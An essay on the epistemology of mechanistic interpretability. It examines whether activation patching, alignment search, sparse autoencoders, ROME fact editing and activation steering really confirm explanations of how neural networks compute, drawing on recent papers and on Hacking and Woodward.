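Even a single direction can pass for the wrong reason, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes a number x and returns the same number. In between are three units, which we can call c, d and e:

$$(c, d, e) = (x, 0, x), \qquad \text{output} = 0 \cdot c + 2 \cdot d + 1 \cdot e$$

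Unit c tracks the input but does not affect the output. Unit d can affect the output, but it is 0 for every input. Only e carries the input to the output.

Now take the diagonal direction between c and d, v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), and patch along it from a run with input 1 into a run with input 0. The patch adds to the base activation the difference between the two runs along v:

$$h' = h + (v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h)\,v = (0,0,0) + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,v = (0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0)$$

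The output is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the same output the network would return for the source input. The table compares this with the other patches.

| Part patched | (c, d, e) afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| c | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| d | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| c and d together | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| e | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Diagonal direction of c and d | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 1 |

The diagonal patch takes the difference between the runs from c and writes half of it into d, which affects the output. No ordinary input sets d to 0.5. Ablation also fails to expose the problem. If the input is 1 and the researcher removes the diagonal component, the units become (0.5, −0.5, 1) and the output falls to 0, which makes the direction look necessary. Patching c and d together exposes the problem, because replacing the full values of both units leaves the output unchanged.

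Woodward requires that an intervention on X not affect the output by a route that bypasses X. If X is the feature as recorded in c, the diagonal patch violates this condition because its whole effect runs through d. If X is the position along the diagonal, the patch is a proper intervention and X is a cause of the output. The control claim is then true, and so is a localization claim about that coordinate. But it does not follow that the network carries information about its input along the diagonal in an ordinary run.

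Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction that marks whether the repeated name came first or second in the sentence. One search covered the activations inside the layer 8 MLP block, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little to the circuit, and another covered the residual stream after that layer. They measured the percentage by which each patch lowered the logit difference between the right and wrong names. If the drop exceeds 100%, the average logit difference favors the wrong name.

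| Location | Whole location patched | Direction patched | Direction patched without its disconnected part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP block of layer 8 | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

The "disconnected part" corresponds to unit c. The MLP block compresses 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of variation in the activations have no effect on anything later. When the researchers removed the disconnected part of the direction, most of the effect in the MLP block vanished, while the direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect. They conclude that patching a direction can work, but that its effect on the output is not enough evidence to say that the model represents something there.

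Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". In the small network, one can replace c and d with their sum and difference, suitably scaled. Each new unit then carries a copy of the input, and the output becomes x − x + x. On this description, the diagonal patch changes one of two copies that normally cancel, and the network really does contain that copy. Makelov and colleagues agree that the two descriptions are equally good for their small example. But they expect the effect in every MLP block that sits between two components exchanging information, and they think it implausible that a real model contains such a cancelling pair in all of those blocks.

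Wu and colleagues also argue that removing the disconnected part is a bad test, because even unit e fails it. With a base input of 1 and a source of 5, patching e gives 5, but patching only the part of e's direction that the output reads gives 1.8. The result is 1.8 only if this trimmed direction keeps its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues' definition of a patch requires a direction of length 1, and rescaling the trimmed direction to that length gives 5. The objection is still partly right, because the diagonal direction also gives 5 when trimmed and rescaled. This test therefore cannot distinguish e from the diagonal in a network whose output reads a single direction.

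For GPT-2, Wu and colleagues point instead to how often the patch in the MLP block made the model choose the wrong name, which was only 4.2% of the time. They count this as a null result. They add that the logit difference can fall by a large percentage when nothing of interest has changed, as when the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. That is true in general, but the average logit difference on this task is about 3.5, so a fall of 46.7% is substantial. The two teams agree that the MLP block carries little or no information about name position, but disagree about whether anyone who used the method properly would have thought otherwise.

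### Counting the explanations of one small network

In the diagonal case, an extra patch shows which direction matters in an ordinary run. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) asked how many explanations remain when researchers apply the field's usual criteria strictly. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list and test every possible circuit.

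XOR has more than one natural algorithm. A network could compute "at least one input is 1" and "both inputs are 1", and answer 1 when only the first holds. Or it could compute "only the left input is 1" and "only the right input is 1", and answer 1 when either holds. These are different claims about what happens inside the network, because the first algorithm produces the same intermediate values for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), while the second produces different ones.

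The researchers followed both strategies that they find in the field.

| Strategy | Test | Explanations that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Find a circuit, then interpret it | The circuit alone gives every right answer, and each neuron's activations are consistent with a logic gate | 85 circuits, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each |
| Choose an algorithm, then find it in the network | Interchange intervention accuracy of 1 | 159 alignments for only two candidate algorithms, with at least one for each |

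In total, more than 45,000 explanations get perfect scores. One neuron can have several interpretations. For example, a neuron that adds two binary inputs has an activation of 0, 1 or 2. It computes "at least one input is 1" if the researcher counts any activation above 0 as "yes", and "both inputs are 1" if she counts only 2 as "yes".

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, presumably because the network had fewer spare neurons. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers could search only the last few layers, where they found 3,209 circuits.

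The count overstates how many of these explanations are rivals. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. But a network can compute the same thing twice, as GPT-2 small does with its backup name movers, in which case both locations are correct. Likewise, the adding neuron carries enough information for both of its interpretations, and describing it as a sum would include both. The conflict arises when a researcher also claims that the network computes XOR only in this way. Published accounts of circuits often imply this claim, but the usual tests do not support it.

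### Alignments that do the work themselves

Distributed alignment search only rotates the activations, which assumes that the network encodes each variable linearly. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this assumption. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) dropped it in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* and allowed any reversible transformation of a layer's activations. They proved that, under certain conditions, any algorithm for a task can then perfectly match any network that performs the task.

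The idea behind the result is roughly as follows.

1. Suppose every input leaves a different activation in a layer. A flexible enough map can then work out from the activation which input the network received.
2. The map can therefore calculate the algorithm's intermediate value itself and place it in the coordinates that the researcher is going to swap.
3. After the swap, the map has to turn the altered coordinates back into an activation. If some activation in that layer produces each possible output, the map can choose one that produces the answer the algorithm gives.

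Such a match depends very little on the network. The theorem's conditions are mild. It must be possible in principle to list all the inputs, each layer must preserve the differences between inputs and be able to produce every output, and the network must solve the task and have enough room to hold the algorithm's steps in order.

A map that exists in theory may be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and a version of the indirect object task. The candidate algorithm checks whether the sentence repeats the first or the second name and then outputs the other one. With a flexible map, the interchange intervention accuracy was 100% in untrained networks with random weights. Those networks cannot do the task, so the experiment goes further than the theorem, which covers only networks that can.

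Rotations and other linear maps, by contrast, came close to a perfect score in the 410-million-parameter model only once training was complete, and their accuracy rose with the model's own performance. In a small network trained on a version of the shape puzzle, linear maps found P and Q easily in the early layers but much less easily in the third. Flexible maps found them almost perfectly in every layer, so the apparent evidence about where the network stores the two variables depended on the kind of map.

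In practice, the flexible maps failed to fit some algorithms. An algorithm that copies the first shape and then answers in a single step stayed near 50% in the puzzle network with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the map having too little capacity, because the information did seem to be present.

A probe can calculate an answer itself instead of reading it from the network, as Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes did with the colours of Othello discs. Sutter and colleagues show that interventions can have the same problem when a researcher trains the alignment between the network and the proposed explanation, since a powerful alignment can also do the calculation.

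### Features that depend on the size of the dictionary

An alignment starts from an algorithm the researcher has in mind. Sparse autoencoders, like those that found the missing curve detectors, are supposed to find a network's own units without such an algorithm, but the researcher has to choose the size of their dictionary of directions before training. Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain the network's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested this by comparing autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 features, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small.

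Researchers inserted features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one and measured how accurately the smaller one rebuilt the activations. Some features improved accuracy, which meant they held information that the smaller autoencoder had missed. Others reduced it, which meant they duplicated something already there. Lin and Liu (2026) report in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that about a third of the features in the larger autoencoder were absent from the smaller one.

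A description that omits a third of the features can still be consistent with one that includes them. But a researcher cannot infer that a network lacks a feature just because her autoencoder has not found it.

The other result, from Leask and colleagues, is more damaging. They trained a second autoencoder on the directions of an existing one and found that many features split into simpler parts. A feature for Einstein, for example, split into features such as scientists, Germany and famous people. They attribute such combined features to training, which rewards the autoencoder for using few features at a time. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, a dictionary with one feature for each colour and each shape has six features and needs two of them to describe a blue square. A dictionary of nine can have a feature for each combination and so needs only one, although the network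 may never treat blue squares as a unit.

An intervention would not obviously decide between the dictionaries. If removing the Einstein feature makes a model less likely to mention relativity, removing the simpler features that compose it might well do the same. Both results would support claims about control without showing whether the network has one unit here or several. Joshi and colleagues therefore hold that an autoencoder's training supports only the claim that its features rebuild the activations sparsely, not that they are the one correct set. Rabiza's example, in which 512 neurons became more than 4,000 readable features, shows that a good decomposition exists for that network, but the number of features depends as much on the researchers' choice of dictionary as on the model.

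### Underdetermination and three replies

Philosophers of science call a theory underdetermined when the available evidence supports a rival equally well. Méloux and colleagues compare their results to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the same motions using different quantities and make identical predictions. Sometimes more evidence would decide between the rivals. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. They recommend that researchers claim only what all the remaining explanations have in common, and say which experiments excluded the others.

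Neural networks are an unusual case because researchers can inspect every activation and follow the calculation number by number. Rival theories in physics may disagree about things that nobody can observe, whereas rival explanations of a network are different summaries of a calculation that is fully observable. Some summaries are still wrong, and experiments can rule out some of these. For example, patching c and d together excludes the account on which the diagonal alone carries the signal. It is less clear what further experiment should decide between the explanations of the XOR network, since they already agree with the network on every test in their class.

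One reply is to restrict the alignment between algorithm and network, for example to linear maps. Linear maps did not match untrained language models to the algorithm, so a high score with a linear map is evidence about the network and not just the map. But it supports only the conditional claim that the network implements the algorithm if it encodes its variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite studies that found some concepts encoded in other ways, and they see no principled rule for how complex the map may be. Restricting the alignment also fails to rule out some rival explanations. The misleading direction in GPT-2's MLP block was linear and one-dimensional, and Méloux and colleagues aligned their algorithms with plain groups of neurons. Preferring the simplest circuit does not help much either, since Méloux and colleagues doubt that one additional node is a reason to dismiss an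 entirely different explanation. Lin and Liu think researchers should at least state the assumption that their causal claim depends on.

Wu and colleagues ask instead for generalisation. They object that Makelov and colleagues, in a separate experiment on factual recall, fitted a direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction could pass that test by encoding only "return the other answer", so any model that gives answers would pass. In their own experiments on the indirect object task, Wu and colleagues trained an alignment on two sentence patterns and tested it on a third. This is an improvement, because an alignment that had only memorised its examples would fail.

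How much generalisation proves depends on how different the new examples are from the training examples. Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on held-out examples of the same kind and still reached 100% on random networks. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the model would help, since any score that the copy matches cannot be due to what the model learned. Generalisation supports the claim that the algorithm predicts how the network will respond to new swaps, but it cannot distinguish between two algorithms that predict the same responses. Wu and colleagues concede that a sufficiently complex model is likely to have several fully correct abstractions.

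The remaining reply is to stop looking for a single answer. Williams and colleagues criticise the hope of "carving neural networks at their joints", a phrase from a survey of open problems in the field. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, cells and molecules without asking which of these is the true level. A neuron's firing can help explain behaviour, and can itself be explained by the opening and closing of ion channels. Williams and colleagues therefore judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand. Leask and colleagues similarly recommend trying autoencoders of several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task, though they remain unsure whether canonical units exist.

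Pluralism handles the autoencoder results well. "Einstein" and "scientist plus Germany plus famous person" can both be useful descriptions, much as descriptions of organisms and of cells are. It is a less complete answer to Méloux and colleagues, who anticipated it. They held the purpose and the level of description fixed and still found thousands of explanations, which compete in the way that different accounts of the same cells do. A pluralist can accept all the explanations that describe computations the network really performs, and can call the choice among the rest a matter of convenience. But a researcher who takes this view can no longer speak of "the mechanism". She can still claim that changing these parts in these ways alters the output as her algorithm predicts, but not that the network works in this way rather than another.

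Judging explanations by their use can still rule out some that pass the causal test. Someone who believed that the diagonal direction carried the signal would expect the network to make errors if she froze c and d at 0, since the direction lies entirely within those two units. But the network would still return its input correctly. Her explanation fails as a guide to intervention, which is one of the purposes that Williams and colleagues name, so they have a reason to prefer unit e without believing in one true decomposition.

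## Does successful steering or editing confirm an explanation?

In Makelov and colleagues' small network, an intervention showed that an explanation was wrong. Many researchers also count a successful intervention as evidence for an explanation. Suppose a researcher explains what part of a network does and uses that explanation to predict how changing the part will affect the network's behaviour. She makes the change, and the behaviour shifts as she predicted. It would seem a strange coincidence if her explanation were wrong.

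Researchers treat success in both editing, which changes a model's weights, and steering, which adds to its activations, as evidence for an explanation. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) found that their edits worked best in the region where their measurements had located facts, and took this as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores them. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) write in *Steering LLMs?* that successful steering with a sparse-autoencoder feature "would confirm" the feature's label. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) more cautiously describes such steering as supporting evidence.

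### Spraying electrons

The best-known philosophical argument that we can show something is real by manipulating it is Ian Hacking's, in *Representing and Intervening* (1983). Hacking described physicists searching for particles with a fraction of an electron's charge. They changed the charge on a small metal ball by spraying it with electrons or with positrons, the electron's positively charged counterparts. He concluded that anything people can spray is real. In his view, people who reliably use electrons to produce effects on something else have better grounds for believing in them than people who only infer them from a theory.

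Woodward's account connects explanation and control more directly, because someone who knows how an outcome would have differed under other conditions knows, in principle, how to change it.

Both arguments support less than the interpretability researcher needs. Hacking argued for belief in entities, not in theories about them, and noted that physicists with incompatible theories of the electron can use the same electrons. By analogy, successful steering is a reason to believe that something in the activations affects the output, but not that the researcher has labelled it correctly. Woodward's account has a similar limit, because a direction can be a cause of the output even if the network does not use it in an ordinary run, as with Makelov and colleagues' diagonal patch.

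Steering or editing a model can succeed without confirming an explanation of how it works. Similarly, anyone can push a clock's hands to show a different time, whether a spring or a battery drives them. The push overrides the clock's mechanism, so it doesn't show how the clock normally moves its hands.

### How much a success is worth

Bayes' theorem shows how much a success should raise a researcher's confidence. Let E be her explanation and S the success of the intervention. Then

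$$P(E \mid S) = \frac{P(S \mid E)\,P(E)}{P(S \mid E)\,P(E) + P(S \mid \text{not } E)\,P(\text{not } E)}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that she starts out undecided, so that P(E) is 0.5, and that the intervention has a 0.9 chance of succeeding if her explanation is true. If it has a 0.6 chance of succeeding when her explanation is false, a success raises her confidence only to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.30) = 0.6. If that chance is only 0.1, a success raises her confidence to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9.

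| Chance of success if the explanation is false | Confidence after a success | Confidence after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

In the top row, a failure changes her confidence much more than a success does. Ten independent successes in that row would raise her confidence to 0.98, but repeating the experiment would probably raise it less, because the results are unlikely to be independent. If one edit worked because it overrode the network's normal processing, the next nine probably worked for the same reason.

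How severely a successful intervention tests an explanation depends on how likely the intervention would be to succeed if the explanation were false. Researchers can estimate that chance by making the same intervention in places where the explanation implies it should not work.

### Editing a fact where the model seems to store it

Meng and colleagues first looked for the activations that matter when GPT-2 XL completes a factual statement, such as by adding "Seattle" to "The Space Needle is in downtown". Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that adds noise to the subject, here "The Space Needle", and measures each patch's effect on the probability of the right answer.

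Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. The peak effect at that token was 6.6 points for MLP blocks and 1.6 for attention. The researchers therefore proposed that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name, and that attention later copies those facts to the end of the prompt.

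To test this, they developed an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats one weight matrix in an MLP block, W, as a lookup table. Given a key k, a list of numbers that encodes the subject, the matrix returns a value that encodes the subject's properties. To insert a false fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris, ROME finds a value v that makes the model answer "Paris", and changes the matrix to

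$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^{T}}{(C^{-1}k)^{T}k}$$

Here C summarises the keys from a sample of Wikipedia text, so that the edit disturbs other entries as little as possible. When the new matrix multiplies k, the fraction reduces to v − Wk, so the result is Wk + (v − Wk) = v. In a simple example without C, W returns (2, 0) for the key (1, 0) and (0, 3) for the key (0, 1). To make the first key return (5, 1), ROME adds (3, 1) to the first column of W. The second key still returns (0, 3).

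Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false facts. After each edit, GPT-2 XL practically always ranked the false answer above the true one, and it did so on 96.4% of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the model ranked the true answer higher 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Fine-tuning one layer inserted the facts just as reliably but lowered that figure to 40.4%. After a ROME edit placed Pierre Curie in medicine, the model described him as a physician but still placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy, as it had before.

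They also made edits at every layer and at different words. Edits generalised best at the subject's last token in the middle layers, as the tracing had suggested.

### Does tracing show where to edit?

Because an average over many facts can hide what happens with each one, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* whether edits to a given fact work better in the layers where tracing locates that fact. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at each layer, restoring five neighbouring layers at a time, and then edited the fact with ROME at each of nine layers separately.

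They scored each edit by the fraction of the possible increase in the false answer's probability that it achieved. An edit that raised this probability from 0.02 to 0.97, for example, would score 0.95/0.98, or about 0.97. If tracing shows where to edit, facts with a large tracing effect at a layer should have high scores there. At layer 6, the usual layer for ROME in this model, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

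Part of this result may be a ceiling effect. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues' further experiments make it unlikely that a ceiling effect explains the whole result. They used four editing methods on tasks closer to what tracing measures, such as erasing a fact, strengthening it, or forcing the model to give the right answer when the subject is noisy. In these experiments the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

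These scores allow a rough estimate of how strongly a successful edit supports the claim that the model stores a fact at the edited layer. Treated as chances of success, they imply that an edit at layer 6 works with probability 0.99 if the model stores the fact there and about 0.96 if it stores the fact elsewhere. A success then raises a prior of 0.5 that the fact is stored at layer 6 to 0.99/(0.99 + 0.96), or about 0.51.

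Meng and colleagues anticipated this by conjecturing that a model could store any fact equally well in any of the middle MLP layers, so edits should succeed at many of them. But ROME also worked at layers 1 and 25, which are not middle layers. And if the layers are interchangeable, a successful edit cannot show which one the model uses.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model gathers across several other layers. They find this surprising, because later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones. They do not conclude that tracing is wrong. Tracing shows where activations carry information about a fact, while editing shows where a change to the weights will alter the answer. Tracing did correctly predict that ROME would work better on average at the last token of the subject than at other tokens. That prediction could easily have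 failed, so its success is better evidence for Meng and colleagues' account than the success of the edits.

Later studies suggest that tracing is more reliable for averages than for single facts. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found the same early site in MLP blocks and late site in attention in four models, including some that fill in masked words instead of predicting the next one. But *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on how the prompt was worded. The layer also varied with the form of the knowledge in *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), where formulas and verbal descriptions of general rules peaked in earlier layers and particular instances in the middle ones.

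Researchers still use tracing to decide where to edit. *Moir* (2026), for example, used it to choose six neighbouring layers in each model. That is a reasonable use of an average, but the evidence does not support the claim that a model stores the location of the Eiffel Tower in layer 16.

### Truthfulness at random heads

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested the same inference with a different kind of edit. They started by applying an earlier method for making a model more truthful to Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. The method involves training a probe on each head to tell true answers from false ones, picking the heads with the most accurate probes, and adding a "truthful" direction to their outputs. Steering the 16 best heads made the answers more truthful while keeping them informative, but steering 16 random heads often had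 no noticeable effect.

This may be weaker evidence that the chosen heads encode truthfulness than it seems, because the method uses the same activations to choose the heads and to compute the directions, and so may produce poor directions for heads with poor probes. Wang and Veitch instead trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, using a technique developed for training models on people's preferences. Editing the 16 chosen heads this way worked about as well as training the model without restricting the changes to particular heads, but editing the 16 random heads often did too.

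They then tried single heads, since 16 might give the researcher too much freedom. Of 24 heads chosen at random, 5 were each enough alone to match the trained model, and none of the 5 had an accurate probe. If that sample is typical, about 200 heads in the model would pass the same test, so a successful edit at one of them can't show that truthfulness is located there.

The result shows that a search for the best edit can install a behaviour almost anywhere, much as a flexible alignment can match an algorithm to an untrained network. The probes may still be right about what the heads contain. The cruder edits were more informative in one respect, because they depended more on what was already in the heads.

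### The Golden Gate Bridge

In the most famous case of steering, Anthropic researchers trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 and found a feature that was active when the model processed text about the Golden Gate Bridge or pictures of it. When they held this feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model said it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

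Jørgensen and Hansen describe the procedure, known as clamping. The autoencoder re-expresses an activation x as a list of feature values and rebuilds x from them imperfectly. The researcher sets one feature f to a chosen value α, rebuilds the activation, and adds back the original rebuilding error. Because the autoencoder rebuilds by adding up directions, everything else cancels and the result is

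$$x' = x + (\alpha - z_f)\,d_f$$

where z is the feature's value before clamping and d is its direction. Clamping a feature from 2 to 100 therefore adds 98 times its direction to the activation.

A push of this size in an arbitrary direction would be very unlikely to make a model talk about one particular bridge, so the result is good evidence that the direction is related to the Golden Gate Bridge. It is much weaker evidence of how the model uses the feature when it answers an ordinary question about San Francisco. The label also would not have led anyone to predict that the model would claim to be the bridge.

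### AxBench

One striking example doesn't show how often steering works. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen methods on 500 concepts at each of four sites in two Gemma 2 models. It tested how well the methods could detect whether a passage contains a concept, and how well they could steer the model to include the concept in its answer to an unrelated instruction. A language model gave each steered answer three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so an answer with grades of 2, 1 and 1 scores 3/(½ + 1 + 1) = 1.2, and an answer with any grade of 0 scores 0.

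The table gives average results for five methods. The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a passage containing the concept above one without it, so 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
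| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Prompting gave the most control, although a person can write a good prompt without knowing anything about a model's internals. Good detection also did not guarantee good steering. Choosing autoencoder features with labelled examples improved detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering, and the linear probe was among the best methods at detection but among the worst at steering.

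Jørgensen and Hansen object that many of the labels were poor, as Wu, Arora and colleagues had suspected. Jørgensen and Hansen chose features by how well their activity matched the tags users had put on Stack Exchange posts, and selected a separate steering strength for each feature. On several subjects, these features steered Gemma 2 about as well as LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of additional weights, but not as well as prompting. They also filtered the features for likely effects on the output, but dropping this filter made only a modest difference.

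That last result is the most useful for judging confirmation, because a feature that responds to posts about baseball might have no effect on whether the model writes about baseball. A prediction based on the match with the tags could therefore have failed. The evidence covers only the best matches, at most 50 per subject, not autoencoder labels in general. When the researchers tested 100 random features with their existing labels, steering worked about as poorly as in AxBench.

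### Pushing a network outside its normal range

Steering may put a network in a state that it never reaches by itself. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that, under practical assumptions, almost surely no prompt can produce the activations that steering creates. A researcher therefore cannot assume that the steered model is doing what the unsteered model does when the same concept comes up. Steering can still provide evidence, since neuroscientists also learn from stimulating brains artificially.

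Steering can work without recreating the model's normal state at the steered layer. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) steered one model to put verbs in the past tense and another to translate English into Spanish, using settings where steering worked well. The steering vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical change in activation when the model did the task naturally, and they had little effect when scaled down to that size. Replacing the activation at the steered layer with one from a run where the model did the task naturally also had less than 2% of the effect of patching all the remaining layers.

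Different vectors may also have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, point out that if some direction has no effect on later layers, a researcher can add any amount of it to a steering vector without changing the output. This is mathematically right, at least for small pushes. Their experiments are less convincing. They added random vectors of length 1 to steering vectors for traits such as politeness and found negligible differences, but the steering vectors may have been much longer, which would make this a minor change. They also found that two vectors for sentiment that pointed in largely opposite directions had similar effects. This could be because many directions control sentiment, or because neither vector controlled it much.

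### Predictions that could fail

Shih and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes much closer to the favourable row of the Bayesian table. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to follow a list of moves and write down the state after each one. Part of the state depended on the order of the moves. The researchers then changed the activations at the token for the current state to encode a different state, but left the written text unchanged.

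A simplified version with a running total shows why this is a good test. Suppose the model has written 5, and the researcher edits its activations to encode 7. The model should then write 10 if the next move is "add 3" and 14 if it is "double". An edit that only pushed the model towards writing "10" would give 10 in both cases.

In the real task, the models applied the next move to the edited state 80% of the time in one version and 91% in the other, compared with about 2% for edits of the same kind in random directions. When the researchers changed the next move, the answer changed to match. If we use 0.80 and 0.02 as the likelihoods in Bayes' theorem, a success raises a prior of 0.5 to about 0.98. This calculation addresses only the rival explanation that any edit of this kind would have the same effect. The test with different moves is needed to exclude another rival, that the edit supplies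 an answer instead of a state.

Ordinary steering could look almost as successful. A steering vector for the same task produced the right next state on 64% of new examples, but only 6% to 13% of its strength lay in the directions the successful edit used. A researcher who looked only at the answers might have thought the two interventions worked the same way.

An explanation usually implies that some things will not change, and researchers can check this too. Meng and colleagues, for example, checked that their edited model still placed Millikan in astronomy. A wrong explanation is less likely to predict both what changes and what stays the same than to predict the changes alone. Comparing a steering direction with others of equal size also helps. When Shih and colleagues did this, Llama responded selectively to the direction for the task, but Qwen also responded to several others.

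A researcher can also predict where steering will fail. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering tends to work for behaviours whose training examples shift the activations in similar directions and form clearly separate groups. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) pursues the same idea with several measures of separation. A researcher can compute these measures before steering and commit to a list of likely failures. Correct predictions would support the general claim that a model represents some behaviours as directions, but not any particular account of how it uses them. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that in the most common type of failure, the activations for a prompt pointed away from the steering direction, which it interprets as a sign that the model does not encode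 the concept for that prompt.

Without such predictions, the narrower claim is safer. Joshi and colleagues hold that if an intervention raises a model's refusal rate, the researcher may conclude that intervening there changes refusals under the conditions she tested, but not that she has found the refusal mechanism or that the effect will survive new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals).

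### Controlling a brain with a network

Neuroscientists face the same question when they use artificial networks as models of the brain. In *Using deep neural networks and similarity metrics to predict and control brain responses*, Grujičić and Illari discuss a 2019 study by Pouya Bashivan and colleagues, who used an image-recognition network to design pictures to activate chosen groups of neurons in V4, a visual area of the macaque brain. The pictures pushed some neurons beyond their usual maximum activity, and in another condition they activated one group while keeping others quiet. Bashivan and colleagues regard such control as an important test of understanding.

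Grujičić and Illari accept that the study achieved prediction and control but deny that it explained how the brain recognises objects. It linked pictures to neurons but did not follow the effect forward to what the animal recognises, so it did not show what the neurons contribute. It also drove the neurons beyond their normal values. They write that this kind of control might satisfy an engineer but perhaps not a physiologist, who wants to know how the part typically works. The second objection also applies to the Golden Gate Bridge feature. The first applies less well, because researchers can see the feature's effect on the language model's final output.

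Grujičić and Illari compare this study with one from 2022 by Nicholas Sexton and Bradley Love, who replaced the activations in one layer of a network with transformed data from a brain region and checked whether the network still recognised objects. All the visual regions matched the network's later layers best. Bashivan and colleagues, like most earlier researchers, had matched early brain areas to early layers and later areas to later ones. Both interventions worked, but they imply different accounts of which parts of the network correspond to which parts of the brain. At least one account must be wrong, so an intervention based on a wrong account can still succeed. Grujičić and Illari nevertheless think that evidence for a mechanism requires some form of control, and they see both experiments as progress over measuring correlations.

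### Must a good explanation give control?

An explanation can be correct without giving anyone control over what it explains. Seismologists can explain earthquakes that nobody can prevent, and Woodward requires only that the relevant interventions be possible in principle. But interpretability researchers can set any activation to any value, so they cannot blame a lack of control on being unable to intervene. If their explanation describes how a part affects the output, it should predict what happens when they change the part.

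Many explanations label a feature by the text that activates it. Such a label describes what the feature responds to, so it can be right even if later layers hardly use the feature. That may be why choosing features more carefully in AxBench improved detection but not steering. Steering can also fail because it is too strong. In AxBench, stronger steering consistently made the models worse at following instructions.

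Hase and colleagues conclude that a better mechanistic understanding may not always show how best to change a model's behaviour, though they think interpretability will probably help sometimes. Their evidence is about localization, which is a small part of a mechanism. A full account of how GPT-J stores and retrieves facts would include how later layers respond to an edit, and should predict that edits succeed almost everywhere. Tracing did not predict this, so it is incomplete, but it may still be right about where the activations carry information.

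A failed attempt at control can also improve an explanation without refuting it. When Wang and colleagues removed the name movers from the indirect object circuit, the damage was so small that it led them to discover the backup heads. Their account of what the name movers do in an ordinary run still stood.

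## What can small artificial models tell us about large ones?

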